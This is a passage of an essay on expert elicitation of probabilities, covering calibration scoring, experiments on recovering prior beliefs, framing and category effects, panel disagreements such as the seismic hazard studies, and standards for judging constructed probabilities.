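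Cooke's defence is that the seeds only need to detect large differences, which are common. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the newer studies scored below 0.05. In the 33-study analysis, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. That ratio exaggerates the gap in performance because the score falls so steeply. A's ranges contained only four more answers than B's, yet her score was about 460 times as high. The defence is still reasonable if clients use the weights to screen out very poor performers and don't read much into the ranking of the good ones.

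The calculation also assumes that seeds are independent. An analyst might learn little more from ten questions about the same outbreak than from three or four, since an expert who misjudged its size would get most of them wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

O'Hagan makes a more basic objection in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, which is that the cross-validation studies use some seeds to predict performance on other seeds, but the client cares about the target questions. Cooke and Goossens reply that targets can rarely be checked, which is why people ask experts about them, and that a subject with real experts will always have some relevant measurements. They ask whether a client would want an expert who was overconfident and inaccurate on the seeds to have as much influence as one who did well.

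Most clients would say no if the seeds closely resembled the targets. Deciding whether they are close enough takes judgement, and skill doesn't always carry over from one kind of question to another. Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which people who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how strongly quantities depend on one another. The problem is worst for unprecedented targets, such as AI catastrophe.

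O'Hagan also doubts that people can judge the ends of a distribution. He asked participants in a training course to imagine driving a taxi passenger 22 miles to Heathrow on a Friday evening, when the usual time was 33 minutes. Half first gave a time they were 95% confident the journey wouldn't exceed, and the others first gave a time they were "almost sure" it wouldn't exceed. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. O'Hagan uses this against Cooke's protocol, which he says usually asks for a 95% range. It usually asks for a 90% range, from the 5% to the 95% quantile, but this correction doesn't weaken his objection much, because the first group was estimating a 95% quantile.

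An advocate of the classical model can answer that an expert whose 95% quantiles are really something else will do badly on the seed questions and get less weight. That is a good answer for a client who wants reliable numbers, but it doesn't show that the expert had a 95% quantile before someone asked for one. When O'Hagan then asked each group for the other bound, people moved their answers in the right direction, so they could tell the two bounds apart once they had to. This was a single small class, but the result suggests that many people start with a rough idea of a very long journey and turn it into a 95% quantile only when someone asks.

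## Can a belief that existed before the question be recovered?

A belief that existed before the question can be recovered to some extent. People who have just watched a long run of results can report roughly how often something happened, but they are much worse at reporting how sure the results should make them. Cooke's seed questions check answers only against the facts, so they can't show whether an answer matches an earlier belief. Testing that directly requires a belief the experimenter knows without asking. Some researchers have tried to create one by supplying all the evidence a person has on a question. Others have tried to infer one from decisions an expert made before anyone asked for a probability.

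### Supplying the evidence

While preparing a UK protocol for health care, Bojke, Soares and colleagues had 72 students at the University of York run a simulated clinic (*Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, 2021). Most were studying medicine, nursing or midwifery. Each day between 6 and 13 patients arrived, the student chose one of two pills, and a screen showed how many patients got relief. After 10 or 25 days with the better pill, the student gave a distribution for the proportion of all patients it would help.

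The disease and the pills were imaginary, so no student arrived with an opinion about them. The researchers gave the students a tiny earlier trial to start from, in which one pill had helped two out of three patients and the other had helped one out of three. They could then calculate the distribution that Bayes' theorem implies for anyone who had seen exactly this evidence, and compare it with each student's. Wang, Dash and Druzdzel had proposed an early version of this test in *A Method for Evaluating Elicitation Schemes for Probabilities* (2001), assuming that an expert's knowledge is essentially a database of the cases she has seen.

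Each student used two formats that SHELF also offers: median and quartiles ("bisection") and counters stacked in bins ("chips and bins"). These are the average results from *Supplementary material 3*, the statistical appendix:

| | Bisection | Chips and bins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 days: error in the mean | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| 25 days: stated spread divided by correct spread | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 days: error in the mean | 0.096 | 0.088 |
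| 10 days: stated spread divided by correct spread | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Suppose a student treats 240 patients over the 25 days and 144 of them get relief. She should be 90% sure that the true proportion lies between about 0.55 and 0.65. With a spread 4.7 times too wide, her range would run from roughly 0.35 to 0.83. The students got the centre about right, but they expressed too little uncertainty after 10 days and far too much after 25.

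This bias is hard to correct because its direction changed with the strength of the evidence, and an analyst rarely knows how much evidence an expert's opinion rests on. Bojke and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their uncertainty enough. But it isn't clear what the students failed to adjust for, because the 10-day games also made the pill's success rate vary from day to day.

### Why not use almanac questions?

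Most earlier experiments used "almanac" questions about checkable facts, such as the distance from Earth to Mars. Bojke and colleagues avoided them for several reasons. A wrong answer may come from a wrong belief or from a correct belief badly expressed, and the researcher can't tell which. She also can't say how wide one person's range for Mars should be, so she has to ask many questions and count how often the ranges miss the true answer. People also tend to answer such questions by reasoning from other facts, such as how long a spacecraft takes to get there, whereas clinicians learn mostly by watching patients. Randomly assigning people to different formats would still show which format does better, but it might take a prohibitively large sample.

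The clinic game removes much of the variation in what people know, but it doesn't fully separate belief from expression. A student whose answer is wrong may have misjudged what she saw, or she may have judged it well but struggled to express her judgment as quartiles.

### Answers that nobody could have held in advance

In a second experiment, the patients belonged to two groups, and the better pill helped 35% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller one. The students gave one distribution for a population with the mix they had seen, then another for a population split equally between the groups. If 80% of the patients had come from the larger group, the right answers would be about 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.41 for the first population and 0.50 for the second.

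The students had never watched an evenly split population and had no reason to think about one, so they almost certainly worked out the second answer when asked. It was about as accurate as the first. Depending on the mix, the average error in the mean was 0.07 to 0.08 for the second answer and 0.07 to 0.09 for the first. Each mix had only about 24 students, so a modest difference could have gone undetected, and the adjustment was easy. But the result makes it harder to prove recovery by showing that elicited answers match the evidence, because answers built on the spot matched it just as well.

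The researchers also tested how firmly the students held their answers. After another game, they showed each student an invented summary of a group's views. Of the students whose answers agreed with the summary, 5 of 25 revised them, compared with 27 of 47 whose answers disagreed, who moved their means by about 0.05 on average. As in IDEA, the students who revised may not have been merely deferring to the group, and the invented summaries always lay in the direction of the correct distribution.

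The format made a difference here too. Of the 35 students using chips, 20 revised, compared with 12 of the 37 using bisection. If both formats recorded the same belief, students should have been equally willing to change it, although the difference may arise just because chips are easier to move.

### Drawing a distribution

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, found a much larger difference between formats. They recruited 619 people online and showed each of them 100 numbers from 1 to 10 in a minute, as if drawn from a huge bag of numbered ping-pong balls. The participants then predicted what another 100 draws would look like. Some did this by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Others answered standard questions, such as what number would be on the 11th or the 50th ball if all 100 were lined up from lowest to highest.

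| | Graphical method | Standard questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, in units on the 1 to 10 scale | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Answers exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Answers wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Share of balls inside ranges meant to hold 80% | 82% | 48% |
| Average shift when the same numbers came in another order | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Participants saw the same numbers whichever way they answered, so the standard questions failed to capture a good deal of what they had learned. Much of this loss came from confusion. The standard questions were arranged from lowest value to highest, so the answers should never have fallen along the row, but only about 40% of the people answering them met this requirement. Among those people, the average error was only 26% larger than with the graphical method, or about 1.2 units. Excluding the out-of-order answers therefore removes roughly four-fifths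 of the gap, though the people who remain may also have been more careful.

Goldstein and Rothschild consider two explanations for the graphical method's better results. The method might correct a poor mental picture, as a spelling checker corrects poor spelling, or people might have an accurate picture that the standard questions distort. They favour the second because the method did better on so many different measures. This is good evidence for part of the measurement view: people had some information in their heads before the question, and the graphical method recovered more of it than the standard questions did.

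Goldstein and Rothschild suggest that placing 100 balls may lead people to search their memories bit by bit, whereas a direct question would get a quick answer based on typical values. If so, participants remembered numbers and assembled the distribution as they drew it. The experiment can't show whether they did this or copied a distribution they already had in mind. Goldstein and Rothschild planned to track mouse movements to see how people build their drawings. They also proposed asking people to state medians and averages from a distribution they had just drawn, which would show how much of the error comes from summarising rather than remembering.

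Chips and bins gave the York students no comparable advantage. They were a different population with proper training, but they also had a different task. A drawing of 100 future balls describes how varied the balls are, which is different from a credence about an unknown quantity. In one of the sets that Goldstein and Rothschild used, 96 of the 100 balls lay between 3 and 8, but someone who remembered them perfectly should be 90% sure that the average of the whole bag was between about 5.2 and 5.8. The York students had to make this second kind of judgement, about how precisely a sample estimates a proportion, and they did it badly. Experts in a real elicitation usually have to make it too.

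### Planted data and planted credences

Both experiments gave participants data and assumed that they formed a belief from it. *Supplementary material 2*, the design document for the York experiments, states that if participants paid full attention and had no other source, the data "should form their subjective beliefs". But a student might finish the game thinking only that the pill helped a bit more than half of her patients. That would be enough to choose between the pills, since she would only need to judge which works better, but she might have no lower quartile in mind until she had to give one on the form.

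*Belief assessment* (1995) treats forming a belief and assessing a probability for it as separate steps in constructing a subjective probability. The experimenters control the input to the first step and observe the output of the second. The York students also gave several distributions each, so after the first game they knew they would be asked again and could prepare an estimate as they watched, unlike an expert who never expected to be asked.

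Planting the credence itself would be harder. An experimenter could tell people that an event has a probability of 0.3 and ask them for the probability a week later, but this would mostly test whether they remembered the number.

Success with planted data is most relevant to experts who have seen many similar cases, such as a nurse who has dressed several hundred wounds and is asked what proportion heal within six months. A clinician asked about ten-year survival after a therapy introduced three years ago, or an engineer asked whether a particular dam will fail this winter, has no such set of cases to remember and must combine partial records, physical theory and analogies. The closest the experiments came to this was the evenly split population, where the students had seen every component and needed only a weighted average. The experiments therefore show that some formats transmit learned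 frequencies better than others, but not that an expert holds a distribution for a one-off event when she has never seen a sample of similar events.

### Inferring a credence from past decisions

*Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (Falconer, Frank, Joshi and a co-author, 2024) describes a way to infer an expert's probabilities from decisions she has already made to prevent some bad event, without asking her anything. The method is appealing because those decisions came before the elicitation, so no facilitator can have influenced them.

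Their example is parole. The event A is that a prisoner commits a crime after release, the decision Y is to refuse parole, and X is the information about the case. The analyst fits a statistical model to past cases, which gives the probability of refusal for any X. She then assumes that this probability is about the same as the board's credence in A:

P(A | X) ≈ P(Y | X)

For a new prisoner, she draws many plausible versions of the model's coefficients, calculates the probability of refusal under each, and fits a curve to the results. That curve becomes the board's inferred distribution for reoffending.

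Falconer and colleagues used 9,580 first hearings before the New York State parole board, which refused parole in 6,962 of them. Their model used each prisoner's age, gender, ethnicity, crimes and sentence, and it correctly predicted about 80% of the decisions not used to fit it. Always predicting refusal would have been right about 73% of the time. For a 34-year-old convicted of burglary, the inferred probability of reoffending was about 0.22. For a 23-year-old convicted of possession it was 0.71, and for a 29-year-old convicted of driving under the influence it was 0.994, with a 95% range from about 0.989 to 0.998.

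Hardly anyone could be 99.4% sure that a particular drunk driver will commit another crime. The figure is much easier to believe as the probability that the board will refuse him parole.

### What the board would have to be aiming at

Falconer and colleagues reason that a refusal implies the board thought reoffending likely. That inference depends on how the board weighs its two possible mistakes. Suppose it considers a crime by a released prisoner four times as bad as refusing parole to someone who would not have reoffended. It should then refuse whenever its credence in reoffending is above 0.2, because at 0.2 the expected harms are equal (4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8). If it consistently gives one type of prisoner a credence of 0.3, it will refuse all of them, and the model will produce a probability close to 1. For the method to return 0.3, the board would have to refuse 30% of these prisoners and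 release the rest, which makes little sense as a policy.

Boards may also refuse parole because the crime was grave or because they fear bad publicity, whatever they think of the risk. When Falconer and colleagues changed only a prisoner's recorded ethnicity, the inferred distribution moved. The board may have believed that ethnicity predicted reoffending, or it may have demanded stronger reassurance from some groups at the same level of risk. As the researchers point out, ethnicity may also have stood in for information that the board had and the data set lacked, such as the case worker's report. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) studies how people and language models guess which of two cages a sample of balls came from. It distinguishes the probability of a choice from a subjective belief, and allows that a decision rule may have no connection to any well-defined belief.

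The width of the inferred curve is also a problem, because it comes from the analyst's uncertainty about the model's coefficients, which shrinks as the number of records grows. Falconer and colleagues read a narrow curve as a sign that the expert is fairly certain. But with a hundred times as many similar hearings, the curve would be about a tenth as wide, even if the board had been just as unsure about every prisoner.

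Medical diagnosis is a more promising case, since a pathologist is mainly trying to be right. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty*, trained a neural network on 3,152 images of colon tissue, each labelled with the majority diagnosis of seven pathologists. They could check whether the network was less certain about images on which the pathologists had disagreed. But they wanted the experts' uncertainty about whether the patient would develop colon cancer, and the pathologists had only said which of two kinds of growth was on the slide. A pathologist can be sure that a growth is precancerous and still expect the patient never to get cancer, because a surgeon will remove it. The pathologists may also each be quite certain of their own diagnosis when they split four to three.

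If an analyst knew what an expert was trying to achieve and how bad each kind of mistake would be for her, the analyst could infer from a decision whether her credence was above or below a certain threshold. For example, an engineer might spend £1 million to have the reservoir lowered tonight to avoid a £20 million disaster. If lowering the water removes the danger and she cares only about money, she must think the chance of failure by morning is more than about 5%. To narrow that down, the analyst would need many similar decisions with different costs, but few engineers ever face even one such decision.

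## Do different procedures and panels give the same probability?

Different procedures and panels often give different probabilities, and some of the differences are in the direction you would expect from the procedure's design. This evidence is easier to collect than evidence from planted or inferred credences, because nobody needs to know what the expert believed beforehand. The differences count against the idea that elicitation simply reads off a number already in the expert's mind, but a biased procedure can still measure a belief the expert already had.

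### Numbers and categories in the question

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes an exercise that O'Hagan ran on ten training courses over four years. He told participants that 52.0 million people in England and Wales had answered the 2011 census question about religion, and that 33.2 million of them were Christian. The other 18.8 million included Muslims, Hindus, people with no religion and several smaller groups. He asked for the probability that there were more than 8 million Muslims and the probability that there were more than 2 million, and randomized which question each participant got first. About 90 people answered in each order, and they couldn't change their first answer after seeing the second question.

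On all but one course, people who started with 8 million gave higher average probabilities for both questions. On the remaining course, they did so for only one question. If the order had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1% chance of this group giving the higher average on a given question in at least nine of ten courses. O'Hagan attributes the difference to anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and don't move far enough from it.

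Accuracy doesn't show which order is better. The census counted about 2.7 million Muslims, so the people who started with 8 million did worse on the question about 8 million and better on the question about 2 million. A neutral order is also hard to think of, because any threshold gives people a number that can influence their answers. Even the limits an expert chooses for herself in the Sheffield method can influence what she says next.

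In another exercise, participants on a single course saw China's medal totals at all previous Summer Olympics and gave probabilities for its total at the next one. Everyone had the same seven categories for totals of 60 or more, such as "between 110 and 119". Some participants had one further category, "less than 60", while others had two, "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50". The average probability of a total below 60 was 0.077 with the single category and 0.104 with the two combined. O'Hagan cautions that the sample was small.

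His explanation is that people compromise between what they believe and an even spread across the categories. This is a good kind of reply for the measurement view, because it describes how the instrument distorts the reading, and an analyst could then undo the distortion. Suppose each answer is a weighted average:

stated probability = w × even share + (1 − w) × belief

An even spread would give totals below 60 a probability of 1/8 in one version and 2/9 in the other. The two averages fit the formula if w is about 0.28 and the belief is about 0.06, but a formula with two unknowns will fit almost any two averages, so the fit isn't evidence that anybody held a belief of 0.06. A third version would test the formula. If O'Hagan split "less than 50" again, to make ten categories, the lowest three should together get 0.28 × 3/10 + 0.72 × 0.06, or about 0.13.

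The participants had little reason to hold any view about Chinese medals, but the choice of categories also affects people with relevant experience. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people, including experienced mechanics, how likely various causes were when a car wouldn't start. Some saw a "fault tree" with seven branches, such as a flat battery, a defective fuel system and vandalism. Others saw a shorter tree with three of those branches and a fourth for "all other problems". People with the shorter tree should have moved all the probability of the missing causes to the fourth branch, but they gave the three named branches more probability than people with the full tree did.

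In *Where is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations, which have quite different implications for whether people had a belief to report:

- **Availability.** People don't think of causes that the tree leaves out.
- **Ambiguity.** People aren't sure where a cause belongs. With no branch for the starting system, someone might count a broken starter motor as a battery problem.
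- **Credibility.** People trust whoever drew the tree to have listed the main causes, so they infer that the missing ones are rare.

To separate these, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and had people generate causes in a separate task.

If ambiguity is to blame, people with the two trees answered different questions, and both groups might have reported their beliefs correctly. Winkler and colleagues describe a check for ambiguity, in which one asks whether a clairvoyant could answer the question without requesting more detail. If credibility is to blame, the shorter tree gave people new but misleading information, and a change in belief was reasonable. The availability explanation is harder to reconcile with the measurement view. A mechanic who has replaced dozens of starter motors still knows that they fail when the form doesn't list them, but her probability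 depends on whether the form reminds her. An advocate of measurement can say that she consulted only part of her belief, though "her belief" then means the considered judgement she would reach after remembering everything relevant.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that even experts in decision analysis gave probabilities that depended on the categories offered. They suggested that people start by giving each category equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They also found a weaker effect among people who knew more about the subject. Wording also affects answers in surveys about AI.

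### Two methods with the same three experts

Comparisons of whole procedures are rare. O'Hagan doesn't think anyone can say which of the leading protocols is best at capturing experts' knowledge and beliefs. A proper trial would have to randomly assign many real experts to protocols, and repeat this for many quantities whose true values later became known.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* reports a small study from March 2019, in which Williams, Wilson and Wilson used both methods to elicit five probabilities from three consultants. The consultants had helped develop or study a new test for motor neurone disease, and the probabilities were needed to plan a clinical trial. Two were the chances that the existing test would diagnose a patient at the start and after six months. The other three were the chances that the new test would be positive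 for patients whom the existing test diagnosed at the start, after six months or not at all.

The consultants also answered ten seed questions about the most common form of the disease, such as what percentage of diagnoses in Hong Kong from 1989 to 1992 were of the inherited kind (1.2%). Each consultant first answered every question alone, online. The researchers used these answers for Cooke's model and for a plain average. The three consultants then met, looked at their anonymous answers and agreed on a Sheffield distribution for each question.

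Cooke's model gave one consultant no weight and the other two weights of 0.52 and 0.48. Williams (2022), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods in the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials*, reports that the outer limits given by the consultant with no weight contained the true answer for one of ten seed questions. The other two consultants' limits contained it for eight and seven.

For the five targets, Cooke's weights and the plain average gave fairly similar distributions, but the Sheffield distributions tended to be narrower and usually didn't closely match any one consultant's. The largest disagreement was over patients whom the existing test never diagnosed. One consultant gave a vague distribution centred near the middle, another favoured values below a half and the third favoured values above it. Both averages were also vague, but the Sheffield meeting produced a narrower distribution with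 a single peak. For patients diagnosed after six months, the plain average gave high probability to values near 0.8 and near 1 but low probability to values around 0.9. The researchers could see no medical reason for that gap, which came from averaging the curves of consultants who disagreed.

Each consultant thought the new test would do about equally well on patients diagnosed at once and on those diagnosed six months later, and this did not change with the procedure. Any average would preserve that view automatically, but the consultants could have abandoned it in the meeting and didn't. They may well have made up their minds about the comparison before they arrived, even if they hadn't settled on the numbers.

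The researchers compared the methods on the seed questions, and Williams later rescored the same consultants' answers using a different type of fitted curve:

| | Cooke's model | Sheffield method | Plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: squared error of the median (lower is better) | 14.7 | 18.8 | 26.6 |
| Original: logarithmic score (lower is better) | 36.3 | 34.9 | 37.3 |
| Original: quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
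| Rescored: squared error of the median (lower is better) | 19.3 | 12.8 | 29.0 |
| Rescored: logarithmic score (lower is better) | 3.14 | 2.20 | 2.96 |
| Rescored: quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.05 |

A distribution gets better logarithmic and quadratic scores when its curve is high at the true value. The Sheffield method beat Cooke's model on two of the three measures both times, but not the same two. Cooke's weights for the two remaining consultants also changed, to 0.73 and 0.27.

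I wouldn't rely much on the ranking, because it comes from only ten questions and three people, and the scores mix units. Some seed questions asked for percentages and others for cases per 100,000 people, so an error of ten percentage points counts a hundred times as much as an error of one case per 100,000. The quadratic score instead gives more weight to questions with tall, narrow curves, which will usually be the ones with small answers.

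The different distributions also don't show that the consultants lacked credences. By the time the consultants agreed on the Sheffield distributions, they had heard one another's reasons, and the facilitators had explained some quantities that the consultants had found unclear when working alone. In some cases the group's answer to a seed question differed from all three private answers, and the facilitator asked the group to justify the change. On the measurement view, what the consultants learned can easily explain the differences.

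### When panels disagree

Williams also questioned a second panel, mostly clinicians who had not helped develop the new test. Williams planned to repeat the original exercise exactly, but the pandemic ruled out meetings, so these experts answered online. Four of them gave a distribution for the probability that the existing test would diagnose a patient at the start. The plain average of their distributions had its main peak around 0.8, whereas the peak for the new test's developers was around 0.6.

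Chance could produce a disagreement about this large with so few people. If individual experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.20, the difference between the averages of a panel of three and a panel of four has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(1/3 + 1/4), or about 0.15. The panels may also have disagreed because the developers had different experience of the existing test, or because they had answered in proportions while the clinicians had to say how many of 1,000 patients the test would diagnose.

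The disagreement mostly disappeared when Williams combined the same answers with a Bayesian model, which uses the seed questions to stretch or shrink each expert's ranges before pooling them. The model stretched the upper half of one clinician's ranges by a factor of more than 17. The pooled distributions were wide and had no sharp peak, which made them more likely to overlap. So whether the two panels agreed depended partly on a formula that an analyst chose after the experts had answered.

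The same problem arose on a much larger scale in the late 1980s, when Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each studied earthquake hazard in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Such studies combine experts' judgements about where earthquakes start, how often they happen and how strongly they shake the ground at a distance, and produce a family of hazard curves for each site. Each curve gives the yearly frequency of shaking above each level, and the spread between curves represents the experts' uncertainty and disagreements.

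For most sites, the two studies' mean curves differed significantly, while their median curves were much closer. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) write in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, the guidance that followed the dispute, that nobody understood why at the time. They later identified differences in both the experts' inputs and the procedures for handling those inputs as key reasons. They concluded that procedure was the more important source of disagreement in earthquake studies generally.

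An invented example shows how means can differ so much when medians don't. Suppose each expert estimates how often severe shaking hits a power station, in events per 100,000 years:

| | Five experts' estimates | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Panel B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 90 | 3 | 20 |

The sponsors of the 1997 guidance warn that strict equal weighting can let "a single outlier input" drive the final hazard. In the Livermore study, the mean at a typical site was above the 85th percentile of the study's distribution, so the highest estimates strongly influenced it.

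Budnitz and colleagues chose not to carry out a forensic review of the two studies, which might have shown how much of the gap came from the experts and how much from the aggregation. In the invented example, there is no single way to divide the gap between the two, because replacing the expert who said 90 with one who said 5 would close it entirely, and so would using medians instead of means. An analyst can still report the effect of changing one while holding the other fixed, but the two effects needn't add up to the total gap.

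The earthquake dispute is weaker evidence for the construction view than it may seem, because the expert who said 90 could have believed it for twenty years. The procedure determined how much that belief counted in the final number.

To learn more from panels, an organiser would have to assign experts to them at random, as Hemming and colleagues did with their eight reef groups, and also assign the procedures at random. Suppose 160 experts, whose estimates again have a standard deviation of 0.20, form 20 panels of eight, with ten panels using each procedure. If discussion adds no further spread, the difference between the two procedures' overall averages has a standard error of about 0.03. Chance differences in who sat on which panel would then be very unlikely to produce a gap of 0.10. But few specialist fields have 160 experts available for such a study.

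### Bias around a credence, or no credence?

A shift in a predictable direction could still be bias around a real credence. Suppose an engineer's credence that a dam will fail this winter is 0.25. If a form with few categories lowers her answer by 0.05 and a form with many raises it by 0.05, she will say 0.20 on the first and 0.30 on the second. An engineer who doesn't already have a credence, and builds a number from whatever the form brings to mind, could give the same two answers.

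More forms would help to tell them apart. If one belief per person and one fixed rule for the distortion predicted the answers on a third, fourth and fifth form, we could reasonably think the belief was real, or at least that something stable lay behind the answers. The prediction of about 0.13 for the extra medal category is a small version of this test. If each new form needed its own correction, the supposed belief would add nothing to the explanation.

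Letting people see the conflict between their answers would also help. In O'Hagan's census exercise, nobody could go back to the first answer. A facilitator could instead show the engineer both forms and both of her answers, and ask what she now thinks. She might say that the short form had made her forget about burrowing animals, which would be a good reason to prefer the long one. An experimenter could do this with several hundred people, starting half with each form. If both halves settled on about the same number, that would suggest that people can reach a stable, considered judgement through careful questioning, though not necessarily one they already held.

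The strongest evidence for construction would be a difference between the two halves that persisted. People who started with the short form would settle near 0.20 and people who started with the long form near 0.30, even though everyone had by then seen both lists and could give no reason for preferring either. There would then be no grounds for calling either form the unbiased one. The only basis for saying that each person had a true credence of 0.25 all along would be that 0.25 is halfway between the two answers.

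Fox and Clemen's finding that knowledge weakens the effect of categories suggests that whether different procedures give the same probability depends on the person and the question. A mechanic who has kept records of breakdowns for years may give much the same figure for flat batteries whichever form she fills in. The form will probably matter much more if she is asked how often a type of engine that nobody has built will fail to start.

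## If probabilities are built, what makes some better than others?

A probability can be well or badly built, even if nobody held it beforehand. Writers on elicitation have proposed at least six standards for judging one: whether it fits the expert's other probabilities, comes from people who did well on similar questions, has a good argument behind it, results from a careful process, represents the views of a whole field, or is good enough for the decision at hand. The same panel can do well by some of these standards and badly by others.

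Suppose five engineers are judging whether an old clay-cored dam will fail this winter. Four give probabilities of 1%, 1%, 2% and 2%. The fifth says 30%, because water from one drain turned cloudy in October, which could mean it is carrying clay out of the core. If lowering the water costs £1 million and a failure costs £20 million, as in the earlier reservoir example, the owner should lower the water if the probability of failure is above 5%.

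### Coherence and accuracy

Checking probabilities for coherence can reveal some mistakes. An engineer might put the chance of failure at 2%, the chance of a serious leak at 20%, and the chance of failure after such a leak at 30%. The last two figures imply that the chance of failure is at least 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so she has to change something. She could raise the 2% to 6%, cut the chance of a leak to about 6.7%, or cut the chance of failure after a leak to 10%. Any of these changes would make her figures coherent, so she needs some other reason to choose between them.

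The fifth engineer can be coherent too. If he gives a leak a probability of 60% and failure after a leak 50%, the two multiply to his 30%. Winkler and colleagues expect experts' probabilities to differ, since experts may have different information or interpret it differently. Checking for coherence can reveal inconsistencies within one engineer's answers, but it can't show which of several coherent sets of answers is better.

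Accuracy on comparable questions is a much stronger standard when such questions exist. If the fifth engineer had far outscored his colleagues on Cooke's seed questions about leaks at other dams, the owner would have good reason to listen to him. Without such questions, waiting to see what happens to this dam won't help much. A 2% estimate of failure gives the dam a 0.98 chance of surviving the winter, and a 7% estimate gives it 0.93, so a safe winter would be only slight evidence for the lower estimate.

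Organisers who have no scores tend to rely on reputation instead. Winkler and colleagues suggest choosing experts partly for their publications, degrees, awards and standing among other scientists. But according to Hanea and colleagues, research has found no correlation between credentials or peer recommendations and the quality of people's judgements about uncertain facts.

### A good argument

According to Shafer and Tversky, the owner should ask which engineer analyzed the evidence most cogently and thoroughly. Often nobody can tell how good a set of questions is until someone tries to answer them and sees whether they bring out anything new.

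One of their examples concerns fossils from east of Lake Turkana in Kenya. Alan Walker and Richard Leakey had skulls of three kinds, one with massive jaws, one slighter and one with a large brain, and wanted to know how many species they represented. Large-brained skulls are abundant in Java and China, but nobody had found the massive-jawed kind there, which is evidence against the two being one species.

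To put a number on this, an analyst has to judge how surprising the absence would be. Suppose she starts at even odds (all the figures here are invented). She thinks the chance of finding no massive-jawed skulls in Java and China is 10% if the two kinds were one species and 60% if they weren't. The probability of one species then falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%. She needn't have believed 14% before doing the calculation, but a critic can see that the answer depends heavily on the 10% and can dispute that estimate.

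The owner can analyze the engineers' disagreement in the same way. Suppose the other four ignored the drain, so their average of 1.5% is a fair starting point. To raise that to 30%, cloudy water would have to be about 28 times as likely at a dam that will fail this winter as at one that won't. If dams about to fail always have cloudy water, and rain clouds the drains of one sound dam in ten, the ratio is only 10. The odds of failure then rise from 0.015 to 0.15, a probability of about 13%. None of the engineers gave that number, but the argument for it is clearer than the argument for any number they did give.

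The quality of an argument is a matter of judgement, unlike a score on seed questions. Another owner might think one in three sound dams has cloudy drains after a wet October, which would lower the answer to about 4%.

### A building code for probabilities

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, call for a "building code" for measuring preferences that people construct when asked. They describe faults that can occur during construction and offer guidelines to reduce them. Two analysts can follow the same code and arrive at different preferences, but the code should prevent serious faults in both.

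Payne and colleagues were writing about preferences, but the idea carries over fairly well to probabilities. They also say that the code must suit its purpose. An analyst predicting what a dam keeper will do when an alarm goes off at night might want the keeper's hurried first guess, but if she were deciding whether to rebuild the dam, she would want the keeper's opinion after a week studying the drawings.

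The 1992 nuclear report comes close to setting standards for how to build probabilities. Winkler and colleagues think people can evaluate expert judgements largely by examining the process behind them. Their checklist covers the choice of experts and analysts, training and practice, clear definitions, background material and time to study it. It also covers whether anyone recorded the experts' reasons and whether the analyst can justify any later processing of their answers.

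Two of their cases show why such rules matter. In a study of nuclear reactor safety, an employee of a pump manufacturer had information about how a pump performed under severe stress, but had an apparent conflict of interest. The organisers let the employee testify without joining the panel, so the experts got the information and could decide how far to trust it. Another panel judged how readily certain radioactive elements would dissolve in the brine at an underground waste site. One member, an ocean chemist, didn't at first know the relevant chemistry of that brine. He can hardly have arrived with the probabilities he gave, so their quality depended a good deal on the reading the organisers supplied.

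Recorded reasons also help analysts update probabilities later. If the dam's drain runs clear in December, an analyst who knows why the fifth engineer said 30% can revise that figure, but one who has only the number may have to discard it.

A careful process has recently become easier to follow in health care. *STEER* (Jankovic, Horscroft and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of open-access resources. The University of York's *Structured expert elicitation course* page offers a practical guide, adaptable software, a spreadsheet template, training slides and materials from earlier studies.

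Elicitation practice has plenty of room for improvement. The review *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* covers four appraisals by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises England's health service on treatments. Only one reported training its experts, and it used the STEER materials.

A process can satisfy a checklist even if some of its items haven't been shown to help. Hanea and colleagues say that researchers have tested some of the usual advice, while other advice is merely practical or has no support. For example, they recommend asking for upper and lower bounds on the probability of a one-off event because this should improve the best estimate, but they say this idea hasn't been tested enough. The checklist also leaves the dam owner with a choice, since an analyst could defend either the plain average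 of the five answers (7.2%) or the median (2%).

### Speaking for a whole field

The earthquake guidance that followed the Livermore dispute offers a different reason for preferring one number to another. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which wrote it, wanted a distribution that represents the whole informed scientific community. The panel is only a sample of that community. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, distinguish four things that experts might agree on:

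- one model or one value;
- one probability distribution, which every expert believes;
- one distribution that represents the panel as a group;
- one distribution that represents the scientific community.

They aim for agreement about how expert opinion divides, which they think is potentially the easiest kind to reach. Experts who disagree about earthquakes can often agree about how opinion in their field is split.

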